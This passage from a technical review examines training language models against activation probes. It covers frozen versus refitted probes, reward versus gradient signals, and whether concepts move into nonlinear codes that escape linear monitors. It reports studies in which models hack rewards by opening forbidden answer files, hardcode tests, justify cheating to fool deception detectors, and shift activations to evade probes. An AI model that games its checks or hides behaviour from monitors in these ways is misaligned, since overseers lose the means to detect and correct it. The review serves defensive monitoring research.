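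After both changes, harmful and harmless prompts no longer formed separate clusters when plotted along the two directions in which activations varied most. Teo and colleagues suggest that the model may now represent safety nonlinearly. Two directions out of 4,096 are poor evidence for that, since a linear probe on the full activation might still separate the prompts. If Teo and colleagues are right, the defence would also stop a developer's own linear monitor from working.

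The rerouting results are a reason to doubt that separating harmful from harmless activations has to favour the attacker. Zou and colleagues tried an attack that changes activations along the model's refusal directions, much like the attack in Teo's experiments. It succeeded on 91.2% of requests to the original Llama-3 and 8.7% of requests to the rerouted one. Switching off refusal does little for an attacker if the activations behind the harmful answer no longer lead to coherent text. Rerouting, like the separation loss, pulls harmful and harmless activations further apart, yet it made the model harder to break, at least with this attack. Lu and colleagues tested their sharper boundary only against attacks through the conversation, so it is still unknown whether the boundary would hold against someone who edits the activations.

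## Training a model against a probe

Rerouting trains on a model's activations without a classifier. A developer can also add a probe's score to the training objective, so that training discourages whatever the probe detects. Like monitoring, this method depends on the reading claim, but the claim has to keep holding as training changes the model.

Developers consider training against a probe because a model's outputs can look aligned when the model isn't. If raters reward answers that seem honest, training rewards convincing lies as much as honest answers. A probe on the activations might tell them apart. But the developer also needs the probe to check the trained model. If training only moves dishonest activations to where the probe scores them as honest, the model is still dishonest and the probe can no longer detect it.

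### Two ways to lower a score

Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes text x, and let s(x) be the probe's score for the model's activations on that text. Training tries to lower the average score, Σ p(x)·s(x). By the product rule, a small change in the weights changes this average by

Σ dp(x)·s(x) + Σ p(x)·ds(x).

The sum with dp(x) is the effect of writing different texts, and the sum with ds(x) is the effect of having different activations on the same text. If the developer backpropagates through the probe's score, training uses both sums. If the score is only a reward, a number attached to each finished text, training uses only the sum with dp(x), so it makes low-scoring texts more likely without calculating how a given text's score could change.

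Suppose a model writes a harmful text with a probe score s of 2 half the time, and a harmless text with a score of −2 otherwise. Under the loss max(0, 1 + s), the harmful text has a loss of 3 and the harmless one has a loss of 0. If gradients flow through the score, training can bring the loss to zero by shifting all activations so that every score falls by 3. If later layers don't use the direction of that shift, the model still writes the harmful text as often as before. Reward-only training doesn't favor this shift, because it would raise the reward of every text equally. Activations can still drift as the weights change, but the drift isn't aimed at lowering the probe's score.

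The developer also has to decide which activations the probe reads and whether to refit it during training.

| Setup | How training can lower the score |
|---|---|
| Gradient through a frozen probe | Change the text, or move activations across a fixed boundary |
| Gradient through a refitted probe | Change the text, or move activations faster than the refits follow |
| Reward from a probe on the trained model | Change the text, although activations may also drift |
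| Reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the original model | Change the text |

A frozen copy processes the trained model's text with the original weights, so the trained model can influence the copy's activations only through that text. The activations therefore can't reflect a goal that the trained model acquired during training and doesn't reveal in its writing. This removes part of the reason for using a probe, but the copy's activations could still reveal more than a judge of style would, for example if they represent a confident claim as false.

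### Frozen and refitted probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) passed gradients through the probe's score and compared frozen probes with refitted ones. They started from two models that answer harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 was never trained to refuse, and Llama 3 8B Instruct had its refusal direction removed. They fitted probes at layer 19 on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the loss above applied to every token of its answers. A second penalty kept the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests close to the original ones.

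When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but the model's answers to 100 harmful requests still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, a judge that rates the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. The probes' scores for harmful and harmless text had fallen together until both were on the harmless side of the boundary. A newly trained linear probe could still separate the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

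Other runs refitted the probe after every step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled answers. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, and harmful compliance fell substantially while general ability changed little. Refitting works because it removes the benefit of shifting activations to evade the probe. The loss then stays low only if the model stops writing harmful text, or if its harmful text produces activations that a linear probe can't separate from harmless ones. New linear probes fitted after training still had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, which is good evidence that the concept remained linearly readable.

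However, these AUROCs were measured on a fixed set of labelled answers. They show that the trained model still represents harm when it processes harmful text from elsewhere, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers the model itself still writes.

At the selected checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses to harmful requests. When a user asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model treated "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other responses, particularly from Mistral, were disrupted text. Libon and colleagues explain that a probe objective doesn't specify what a good response looks like. One advantage of this behaviour is that an attacker has less refusal to switch off. Removing refusal directions changed the trained models' harm scores by −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the score of the ordinary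 Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. None of the attacks targeted the probe-based training itself, so the models may be less robust than these results suggest.

Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to be more honest by training it against probes fitted on prompted lies. They measured honesty on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. For example, when a user demanded an article proving that the T. rex never existed, the trained model disputed the premise. But the evaluation used only 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint on the same questions. The improvement is probably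 real, but the ranking of the probes is uncertain.

After training, fresh linear probes for dishonesty had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 on prompted lies. On MASK, which was used to measure the improvement in behaviour, fresh probes reached only 0.73 on the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 on the trained ones. So training preserved monitorability on MASK, but monitorability there was already low before training.

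### The score as a reward

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, compares training with gradients through the probe's score to training on reward alone. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a task in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives an interval that contains the target, and a forbidden file contains the target. The model can get the full reward by opening the file or by learning that the target is always the lowest number in the interval. Training on reward alone raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

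To discourage cheating, the researchers scored each attempt by its highest projection onto a cheating direction at layer 19, standardised the scores across 32 attempts, and subtracted 0.4 times the standardised score from the reward. In one variant, they also let gradients flow through the score. In another, the score came from a probe on a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B. All variants nearly eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the share of honest solutions reached 0.96 to 0.98. Subtracting the score along a random direction didn't help, and discarding the cheating attempts worked in only one of three runs.

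Models trained against a probe also rarely opened the forbidden file in a chess task they hadn't trained on, which, like Countdown, has a forbidden file with the answer. They opened it in at most 0.4% of episodes, compared with 30% for the original model and 99% after ordinary Countdown training.

The variants differed much more in how accurate the original probe remained. With gradients through the score, the probe's balanced accuracy on recorded attempts fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150, while the other variants kept it at 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every checkpoint.

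Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so a uniform shift in the scores could explain the fall to 0.57 even if the probe still ranked every cheating attempt above every honest one. The researchers' second experiment rules this out for harmfulness because it uses AUROC, which a uniform shift doesn't change. With the same models and training data as Libon and colleagues, training with gradients through the probe lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the probe used for training. A new linear probe recovered an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86, so the models had re-encoded harmfulness in a form that was still linearly readable.

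For comparison, Fel and colleagues used the probe's score as the whole reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The probe was a difference of means between harmful and safe answers, computed either on the model being trained and refitted after each update, or on a frozen copy of the original. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the other less likely. The researchers used StrongREJECT to choose the preferred answer. The table gives the harm score on requests not used to select checkpoints, the share of unseen harmless requests answered, and the AUROC of the original probe.

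| Model | Training | Harm score | Harmless requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| | DPO | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 |
| | Gradient through the probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| | Reward, trained model | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| | Reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
| | DPO | 0.52 | 90% | 0.87 |
| | Gradient through the probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
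| | Reward, trained model | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| | Reward, frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

Reward-only training reduced harm the most and kept the original probe almost intact. Fel and colleagues describe the side effect as a few more refusals, but the Mistral model trained with the frozen copy failed to answer a third of unseen harmless requests. A developer who can't accept this might prefer a weaker reward, or the gradient method together with a refitted monitor.

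Each setting had only one run, but two controls support the conclusion that the gradient causes the damage. When the same probe was used only as a reward, it kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. One training objective had left the monitor mostly intact, but adding a gradient through the original probe to it lowered the monitor's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

Longer training made the gradient method worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. The gradient also increased the norm of the activations, and the training code ignored tokens whose activations had more than twice the usual norm. A low loss could therefore mean that activations had grown until the penalty no longer applied.

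A change in a concept's direction is, on its own, a poor sign that a probe has stopped working. Training through the probe turned the harmfulness direction by up to 62 degrees on Mistral. Training with the frozen-copy reward turned it by about 50 degrees, but the original probe kept its AUROC of 0.84. For example, if the difference of class means moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it turns by 50 degrees, but a probe with weights (1, 0) still measures the same gap between the class means.

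### Penalising dependence instead of presence

A model has to represent that a request is harmful in order to refuse it, so penalizing the representation of harm could work against the developer's aim. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested penalties on how much the output depends on a concept, which still allow the activation to contain the concept. If m(h) is the output of interest and v is the concept's direction, the simplest such penalty is (∇m·v)², the squared rate at which the output changes as the activation h moves along v.

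One experiment applied this idea to sycophancy. DPO made OLMo 3 7B, an open model, more likely to abandon its answers to factual questions when a user objected. A language model judged less than 1% of the training examples to be sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs picked out by a sycophancy probe helped only slightly. The best method multiplied the rate of change by the activation's component along v before squaring. It kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all the gains in ability. The AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe still had a perfect AUROC.

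But this form of the penalty can also reach zero if the component along v disappears. In the classifier of landbirds and waterbirds, applying it at the final layer merged the activations for land and water backgrounds, and even a refitted nonlinear probe could no longer detect the background. With the simpler penalty, the background was still readable along the original direction. At layer 9, it stayed readable along that direction under all the penalties on dependence, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more.

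### Preference pairs chosen by a probe

A developer can also use a probe just to label training data. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without alignment training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, they used DPO to train the model to prefer the reply that a probe scored as least toxic over the one it scored as most toxic. As a baseline, they chose the pairs with a toxicity text classifier instead of the probe. The original model wrote toxic replies 23% of the time.

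| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probe used for training kept an AUROC of 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the concept because the model has to tell good replies from bad ones according to the probe's scores. A simpler explanation is that the probe scored the pairs only once, on the original model, before training. This is effectively the frozen-copy setup, so training received no gradient through the probe and could not benefit from changing the model's activations.

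Surprisingly, training with a text classifier seems to have damaged probes that the training never used. But Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and report noisy results. With enough data, a refitted probe should do at least as well as an old one, so scores of 0.770 for the refitted probe and 0.866 for the old one suggest that the refitted probe had too little data. A model that rarely writes toxic text provides few toxic examples for fitting a new probe.

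In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's score to the loss, backpropagating through the score. Toxicity rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the probe, a difference of three replies on 100 test prompts. The training probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, and refitted probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that the scores fell without much change in their order, so a new threshold would restore most of the accuracy. This agrees with what Libon and colleagues saw with frozen probes.

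### Drift and excuses

Even with reward-only training, a model may find text that continues the bad behaviour but gets a good score. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a coding environment where models naturally learn to cheat by hardcoding the answers to test cases. It distinguishes three outcomes of training against a deception detector. The model can stay honest. It can produce deceptive text with activations that no longer trigger the detector (obfuscated activations). Or it can have an obfuscated policy, which usually means that it justifies the cheating in text that the detector scores as honest.

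Obfuscated activations arose from drift during reinforcement learning, whether or not the model was penalized for triggering the detector. The penalty itself encouraged only obfuscated policies, as the researchers' theory predicts for reinforcement-learning methods that don't use a gradient through the detector's score. A probe can therefore stop working as a monitor even if the developer leaves it out of training.

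The researchers also found that a high enough detector penalty, combined with a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model, can produce honest policies. For example, suppose cheating always earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average. The detector scores open cheating at 0.9, cheating with an excuse at 0.3 and honest work at 0.1, and the developer subtracts λ times this score from the reward. Cheating with an excuse then earns the most when λ is between 0 and 2, and honest work earns the most when λ is above 2.

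| λ | Open cheating | Cheating with an excuse | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a weak penalty, the model switches from cheating openly to cheating with an excuse. Honest work becomes the best strategy only when the penalty weight λ is above 2. If the model found an excuse that scored 0.1 on the probe, the same as honest work, no penalty would be high enough to favor honest work. Keeping the model close to the original should help because it makes unusual excuses harder to find.

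### Whether interpretability signals should enter training

Some critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They argue that developers should train only on outputs and reserve interpretability tools for testing. Training against a tool removes the bad behaviours it detects and leaves the ones it misses, so each round makes the tool less informative. The critics also expect companies to assume that a useful method is safe until someone proves otherwise.

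Whether training against a probe reduces the number of deceptive models deployed depends partly on whether another detector still works and on what the developer does with flagged models. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, a probe kept out of training catches 90% of these models, and the developer discards every flagged model. Then 1% of runs lead to a deceptive model being deployed. Now suppose that training against the probe makes four fifths of the deceptive models honest and the rest undetectable by that probe. Only 2% of runs produce a deceptive model, but the developer catches none of them, so twice as many are deployed. If another detector, such as a refitted probe, still catches 90% of the remaining deceptive models, the figure falls to 0.2%. If the developer would have deployed flagged models anyway, training against the probe reduces the share from 10% to 2%,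 even if no detector works afterward.

Defenders reply that every training signal is a proxy, including human ratings of outputs, and that whether training breaks a particular tool is an empirical question. Some goals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, may be much easier to specify with internal signals. Other tools may also still work after one linear probe fails. In experiments by Libon and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, refitted linear probes recovered most of what the original probes had lost, which supports this last point.

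Training only on outputs also carries some risk. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training against a monitor that sees only the final output can still make a model's written reasoning hide bad behaviour. The model may generalise from safe-looking outputs to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces it.

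*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about straightforward uses of this training in language models but supports research on other designs. It gives human motivation as an example. People feel good when they believe that a distant friend is happy, not only when they see it, so the brain's reward system must respond to activity inside the person's own model of the world.

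Refitting the probe doesn't fully resolve the critics' concerns, because it requires labels, which a developer may not have for a hidden goal. For such a goal, training with gradients through the probe's score is a bad choice, because the original probe has to keep working afterwards. Fel and colleagues also consider it an open question whether their mostly favourable results would hold for frontier models and much longer training. The evidence justifies more research, and perhaps limited use where labels are plentiful, but not giving up an independent test for deception.

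### How to train against a probe

1. Use the score as a reward without passing gradients through it. A frozen copy of the original model is the best default reader, because the trained model can't influence its activations except through the text. Use the trained model's own activations if the behaviour leaves no trace in the text, and expect some drift. If reward-only training isn't practical, DPO on pairs that the probe has scored in advance also avoids the gradient.

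2. Keep a detector that plays no part in training or in the choice of checkpoints. It should differ in its data and type, for example a probe fitted on other examples of the behaviour and a monitor that reads only text. Moving the same probe to another layer isn't enough if gradients flow through the score. Training through a probe at layer 19 damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onwards in the experiments by Fel and colleagues. Developers should also check that the held-out detector really stays out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, in at least the second such incident.

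3. Run the same training without the probe penalty. If the original probe declines equally in both runs, the cause is ordinary drift. A larger decline with the penalty points to the probe signal.

4. Check the original probe's AUROC and its false-positive rate throughout training. If the AUROC holds but the alarms stop, reset the threshold. If the AUROC falls, refit the probe on newly labelled examples, including some that the current model wrote. With gradients through the score, refit the training probe after every update, as Libon and colleagues did, because a frozen one is easy to evade. Very frequent refitting may push a concept into a nonlinear form, so fit a nonlinear probe on the same data from time to time.

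5. Stop if the probe loss falls while the behaviour itself doesn't improve, since this is what evasion looked like with frozen probes. Stop too if a refitted linear probe does clearly worse than it does in the run without the penalty, or if activations become much longer than usual.

6. Otherwise, choose a checkpoint by its behaviour and not by the lowest probe loss. Fel and colleagues required at least 95% of the original ability and answers to at least 80% of a set of harmless requests, but unseen requests showed more over-refusal than this limit suggested. Test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts and read a sample of its answers. With extended training on the frozen-copy reward, answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

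## Whether training can push a concept out of linear form

After most of the training runs in the previous section, a newly fitted linear probe could still find the concept. A worse outcome would be a product code, or something like it. Refitting a linear probe would then not restore the monitor, the difference of means would be zero, and LEACE would leave the concept in place. The argument that training against a linear probe leads there needs five claims:

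1. The training objective still rewards the model for using the concept.
2. The penalty blocks the concept's linear code but no other code.
3. The network can write the concept in a nonlinear code.
4. Later layers can read that code.
5. Gradient descent reaches this solution more easily than it drops the behaviour or moves the concept to a new direction.

Networks can write and read nonlinear codes. The developer's training setup determines whether the objective rewards encoding the concept and blocks its linear form. The evidence conflicts mainly about which solutions gradient descent reaches most easily. A small network in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* moved a concept into a nonlinear code, but language models trained against refitted probes did not.

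### When the objective rewards the concept

Training rebuilds a blocked concept only if using the concept lowers the loss. In the small network it does, because the task was designed so that the correct label depends on the concept. In the harmlessness experiments of Libon and colleagues, neither of the two penalties in the loss increases when the model stops answering harmful requests, so the model could drop that behaviour with very little increase in loss.

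The argument is strongest where cheating earns more reward than the model's honest work, for example on programming tasks that are too hard for the model but have tests it can pass by cheating. The Countdown experiment comes closer to this condition, since opening the forbidden file earned the full reward, but an honest solution could earn as much.

The reward for using a concept also depends on how well other features can replace it. Fel and colleagues analyze a linear network that continues training after a projection deletes the concept. If the concept has a correlation of 0.95 with the remaining features, the network at first relies more on those features while recovering about half of its dependence on the concept. It then shifts the rest of the weight back to the concept much more slowly. If training stops when reliance on the other features peaks, the network has recovered about 98%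 of the lost performance, but its output depends on the concept only about half as much as before the deletion. With no correlation, a network that had recovered as much performance would depend on the concept 86% as much as before. In both cases the dependence returns completely with enough training, so a good result from a short fine-tuning run is weak evidence about a long one.

### What a penalty blocks

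Projecting out the difference of means, or applying LEACE, completely blocks a concept's linear encoding at one layer. Penalizing a probe's score is a much weaker constraint, because later layers can still use the linear encoding and the penalty applies only when the model's own text scores too high.

The loss that Libon and colleagues used is zero once every token scores below −1. They applied it only to text the model wrote itself, not to the labelled harmful answers used to refit the probe. So once the model stops writing harmful text, the penalty ends, and training is unlikely to make harmful text that the model only reads harder for the probe to detect.

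A developer could also block nonlinear codes by penalising what a nonlinear probe detects. Libon and colleagues did this with sets of 16 nonlinear probes. New linear probes fitted afterwards had AUROCs of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.87 on Llama, only 0.03 and 0.02 lower than on the original models. A nonlinear penalty removes the advantage of any code that the nonlinear probe can read, but a code built from products of three or more features might still escape it.

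### Why a blocked concept first returns in linear form

Fel and colleagues derive what gradient descent does after a developer inserts a fixed projection into a network. A simplified version of their network has two inputs, the concept y and another useful feature c, which are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer writes the activation z = y·a + c·b, where a and b are learned vectors. The projection P deletes the direction that a had when the developer intervened. The second layer computes the output o = u·Pz, where u is also learned. The target is βy + γc, and the loss is ½δ², where δ = o − βy − γc is the error.

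A small change in a changes the output by y times its component along Pu. Gradient descent therefore moves a at the rate

−E[δy]·Pu,

where E is the average over the data. Just after the projection, the output still contains c but has lost y, so the error is δ = −βy. The average of δy is then −β, and a moves at the rate β·Pu.

Because Pu has no component along the deleted direction, the old code for the concept doesn't change. The new code grows along Pu, the direction the second layer already uses to read c. The growth rate doesn't depend on how much of the new code exists, so growth starts immediately. If β = 1, Pu has length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the second layer stays fixed, the output regains 10% of its dependence on the concept after one step, 65% after ten and 99% after 44.

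This is re-encoding, and a refitted linear probe can find the new direction. Re-encoding also happened in the classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. When Fel and colleagues penalised the output's dependence on a fixed background direction, the average difference between land and water backgrounds moved away from that direction during training. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this movement, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

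In a network with a residual stream, the same push also acts on earlier blocks. Every block before the projection adds its output to the stream, which passes the gradient back unchanged, so each of these blocks learns to write the concept along Pu. Only the output weights of the last block before the projection keep their old component exactly.

Re-encoding can make the concept share a direction with c, so a developer who finds the concept again and projects it out also deletes part of c. In the bird classifier, Fel and colleagues refitted LEACE at every training step and measured the cosine similarity between the background direction and the direction that separates the two kinds of bird. The similarity rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50, an older type of image network. In the sycophancy experiment, the corresponding similarities stayed below 0.1.

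### Writing and reading a nonlinear code

A network can produce a product code without special training. As the section on erasure explained, a ReLU unit that receives the concept and another feature outputs a linear code plus a product code, and a linear eraser removes only the linear one. In the trained small network, the nonlinear code was approximately the concept times a weighted sum of the other features, divided by the length of the input. This formula accounted for 92–94% of the variation in the code, which effectively used only two or three dimensions.

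Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a serious argument that transformers push concepts towards linear form, because attention moves information between tokens with a linear map and the output layer is linear too. They prove that any feature a linear map can read must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. They also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. In one run the output network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded, so the nonlinear output network allowed a nonlinear code but did not force one.

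The theorem offers limited reassurance because it assumes that a linear map can read the feature and then describes where the feature must be. Every transformer layer contains nonlinear units that could decode a product code before it reaches the output layer. Attention could also carry the code's two coordinates unchanged to another token, where a unit could multiply them. The linear output layer is a good reason to expect linear codes near the end of a model, but a much weaker one in the middle layers, where developers often put their probes. In the bird classifier, the layers after the eraser made the background linearly readable again.

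### Why the nonlinear code grows slowly

Suppose y and c are each ±1, the first layer writes the product code k = yc with strength s, and a later unit multiplies k by c with strength r. This adds r·s·y to the output. Just after the projection, the error is −βy, so the gradient for a linear reader's weight on k is the average of −βy·yc = −βc. That average is zero when c is +1 and −1 equally often, so gradient descent can't train a linear reader to use the code.

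The multiplying unit does receive a gradient, but r grows in proportion to s and s grows in proportion to r, so each grows slowly while the other is small. If both start at 0.05, each grows at first at 5% of the speed of the linear code in the previous example, then faster as the other increases. If we ignore the linear route, the output regains half of its dependence on the concept after about 3.0 units of time, compared with 0.7 for the linear code.

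The two routes also compete, because each reduces the error that drives the other. If the linear code has time to grow back, little error remains and the product code stalls. Refitting the projection resets the linear code to zero but doesn't change the product code. In this example, if the developer refits every 0.1 units of time, the linear code removes on average 5% of the error between refits, and the product code grows almost at full speed. If the developer refits every 5 units, the linear code removes 80% of the error, and the product code grows about a fifth as fast. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, may then stop its growth.

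### Refitting the projection every K steps

Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one block of ReLU units before the projection and one after it. The network classified inputs whose label depended on the concept and on other features. After it learned to use the concept, they projected out the concept's direction and trained for another 6,000 steps, recomputing the direction every K steps. They scored the probes by R² and measured accuracy right after one more erasure to check whether the network still depended on a linear code.

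| | K of 20 or more | K of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a linear probe | 0.90–0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| R² of a nonlinear probe | | 0.99 |
| Accuracy just after a new erasure | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it. With infrequent refitting, the linear code returned between refits, and a new erasure damaged the network enough that it did worse than a network without the concept, which is the entanglement described above. With frequent refitting, the linear probe found almost nothing, but the network used the concept nearly as well as it could have before the projection. The nonlinear code grew from 0.04 to about 0.29 of the activation's size.

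This is a toy network, and the table comes from a single seed (one random starting point). The boundary between 10 and 20 steps also isn't stable. In a second version of the experiment with five seeds and K = 20, the linear code returned after each refit for about the first 500 steps. The nonlinear code then replaced it in every seed, and by step 800 a new erasure barely reduced accuracy. A developer who checked after 500 steps would therefore have concluded that refitting every 20 steps was safe.

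When the researchers removed the block after the projection, so that a linear layer read the activations directly, accuracy fell to chance after about 600 steps of repeated refitting. The nonlinear code was still there, but the linear layer could not read it. This fits the explanation that the code develops only when a nonlinear reader develops with it.

A similar experiment on the bird classifier is less informative. The researchers refitted LEACE at the final layer at every step, and a nonlinear probe beat a linear one by at most 0.004 AUROC. But they probed the activations just before the eraser, where the linear probe already scored above 0.96, so a nonlinear probe had little room to do better.

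### What happened in language models

The harmlessness runs are the closest test in language models, because some of them refitted the probe after every update (K = 1). Fel and colleagues fitted new linear probes and new small neural networks to the trained models' activations on 1,000 held-out answers. The neural networks' AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the linear probes', both after 50 updates and after long runs of 400 to 1,000. The gain was about the same in models trained without a harm penalty.

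The flexible probe's own power, which Lee and Kondor warn about, could therefore explain the whole gain. The numbers are also close to the noise. If half of the 1,000 answers were harmful, an AUROC of 0.86 would have a standard error of about 0.012. Each setting also had only one seed. In the mixed code from the first section, a gain of 0.03 means at least 6% of inputs have the product code. But a small effect of the penalty beyond the control's gain could easily go unnoticed.

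Libon and colleagues tested with linear probes, so they would have missed a nonlinear code alongside the linear one, but their results do show that the linear code survived. On three further sets of harmful and harmless text, one of them unrelated to training or evaluation, new linear probes scored at most 0.06 AUROC lower than on the original models, and usually no more than 0.02 lower. The most aggressive variant, which refitted the probe from scratch after every update, gave similar results overall, but the new probes did worse in some later layers. That drop is the only hint in these runs of the toy network's behavior, and the researchers didn't check whether a nonlinear probe could recover the lost performance.

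Several differences could explain why frequent refitting bred a nonlinear code in the toy network but not in the language models.

| Difference | Toy network | Language models | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How training blocks the linear code | A projection deletes it | A penalty on high scores | Partly, in the bird classifier |
| Reward for keeping the concept | The label depends on it | None for harmful answers | No |
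| Anchor to the original model | None | A penalty for drift on ordinary requests | No |
| Length of training | 6,000 steps | 50 updates, or up to 1,000 | Partly, with one seed |
| What training can change | All weights | Low-rank adapters | No |

The bird classifier experiment compared blocking and penalising at the same layer. Projection and LEACE left the background readable only to a nonlinear probe, while all the penalties kept it readable along the original direction. But those penalties acted on how much the output depended on the background, whereas Libon's acted on whether the concept was present. Fel and colleagues also varied the strength of the probe penalty from 0.1 to 8 on Mistral. The original probe's AUROC ended between 0.52 and 0.74, but they don't report whether a stronger penalty increased the gain from a nonlinear probe.

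The anchor compares next-token probabilities on ordinary requests, so it constrains the model's outputs but doesn't directly constrain its activations. It could still discourage a new nonlinear encoding, because one that disturbed ordinary text would raise the loss. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that a strong enough anchor helped to produce honest policies, but it measured behaviour, not the form of the encoding. In the runs discussed here, the anchor's weight was 16 on Mistral and 4 on Llama, and both models kept a linear encoding. The models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of anchor weights.

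The long runs are the best evidence about training length, but they have weaknesses. With gradients through the probe, the activations grew until many tokens passed the cutoff beyond which the penalty no longer applied. Growing the activations was easier than learning a new encoding and how to read it. The text also broke down, and by update 1,000 the Mistral model answered a harmful request with fragments and repeated letters, which makes it a poor test of whether a model could hide a harmful answer. We also can't compare step counts between the experiments, because the toy network's learning rate was 1,000 times higher.

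Adapter size is probably not the reason. Libon and colleagues used rank-64 adapters on the attention and multilayer perceptron weights of every layer, while the toy network's nonlinear code needed only two or three dimensions. The adapters could also change both the layers that write such a code and the layers that read it. But nobody has compared training adapters with training all the weights.

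The most likely explanation seems to be that the language models weren't rewarded for the behaviour. The toy network could reach a low loss only by continuing to use the concept, while the language models could reduce the penalty by writing something else, and they did. In the replication by Fel and colleagues, training through refitted probes at the penalty strength Libon and colleagues used brought harm scores down to between 0.05 and 0.07 within 50 updates. But by then the models answered only 36% to 52% of a set of harmless requests. The results are decent evidence that dropping a behaviour is easier than hiding it when the task doesn't reward it, but weak evidence about behaviours that the task does reward.

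### Pressure that nobody intends

Developers might create pressure for a model to evade a probe even if they never add the probe to a loss. Researchers who deliberately trained models or prompts to evade probes have often succeeded, but ordinary training applies a different kind of pressure.

Long reinforcement learning is one possible source of pressure towards a nonlinear form. The task may reward a behaviour that a monitor is supposed to catch, so the first of the five claims can hold very strongly. But if the probe plays no part in training, nothing blocks the linear code, and the theory gives no reason for a nonlinear one to replace it. The linear direction is more likely to drift. In Countdown, after 150 updates, the refitted probe's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original when no gradient passed through the probe's score, and 0.53 when one did. A refitted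 linear probe worked in all these cases. Fel and colleagues warn that nonlinear evasion develops more slowly than other forms, so the result of a short run may not carry over to a long one.

A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps those with low monitor scores is also optimising against the monitor, even if no run trains against it. Suppose that 28% of versions are honest, 70% misbehave in ways that the monitor detects, and 2% misbehave undetected. Discarding every flagged version raises the share with undetected misbehaviour from 2% to 6.7%. If half of the undetected versions had re-encoded the concept in a way that a linear probe could still read, refitting the probe would catch them, and the share would fall to 3.4%. The remaining undetected versions would be those that no linear probe can read.

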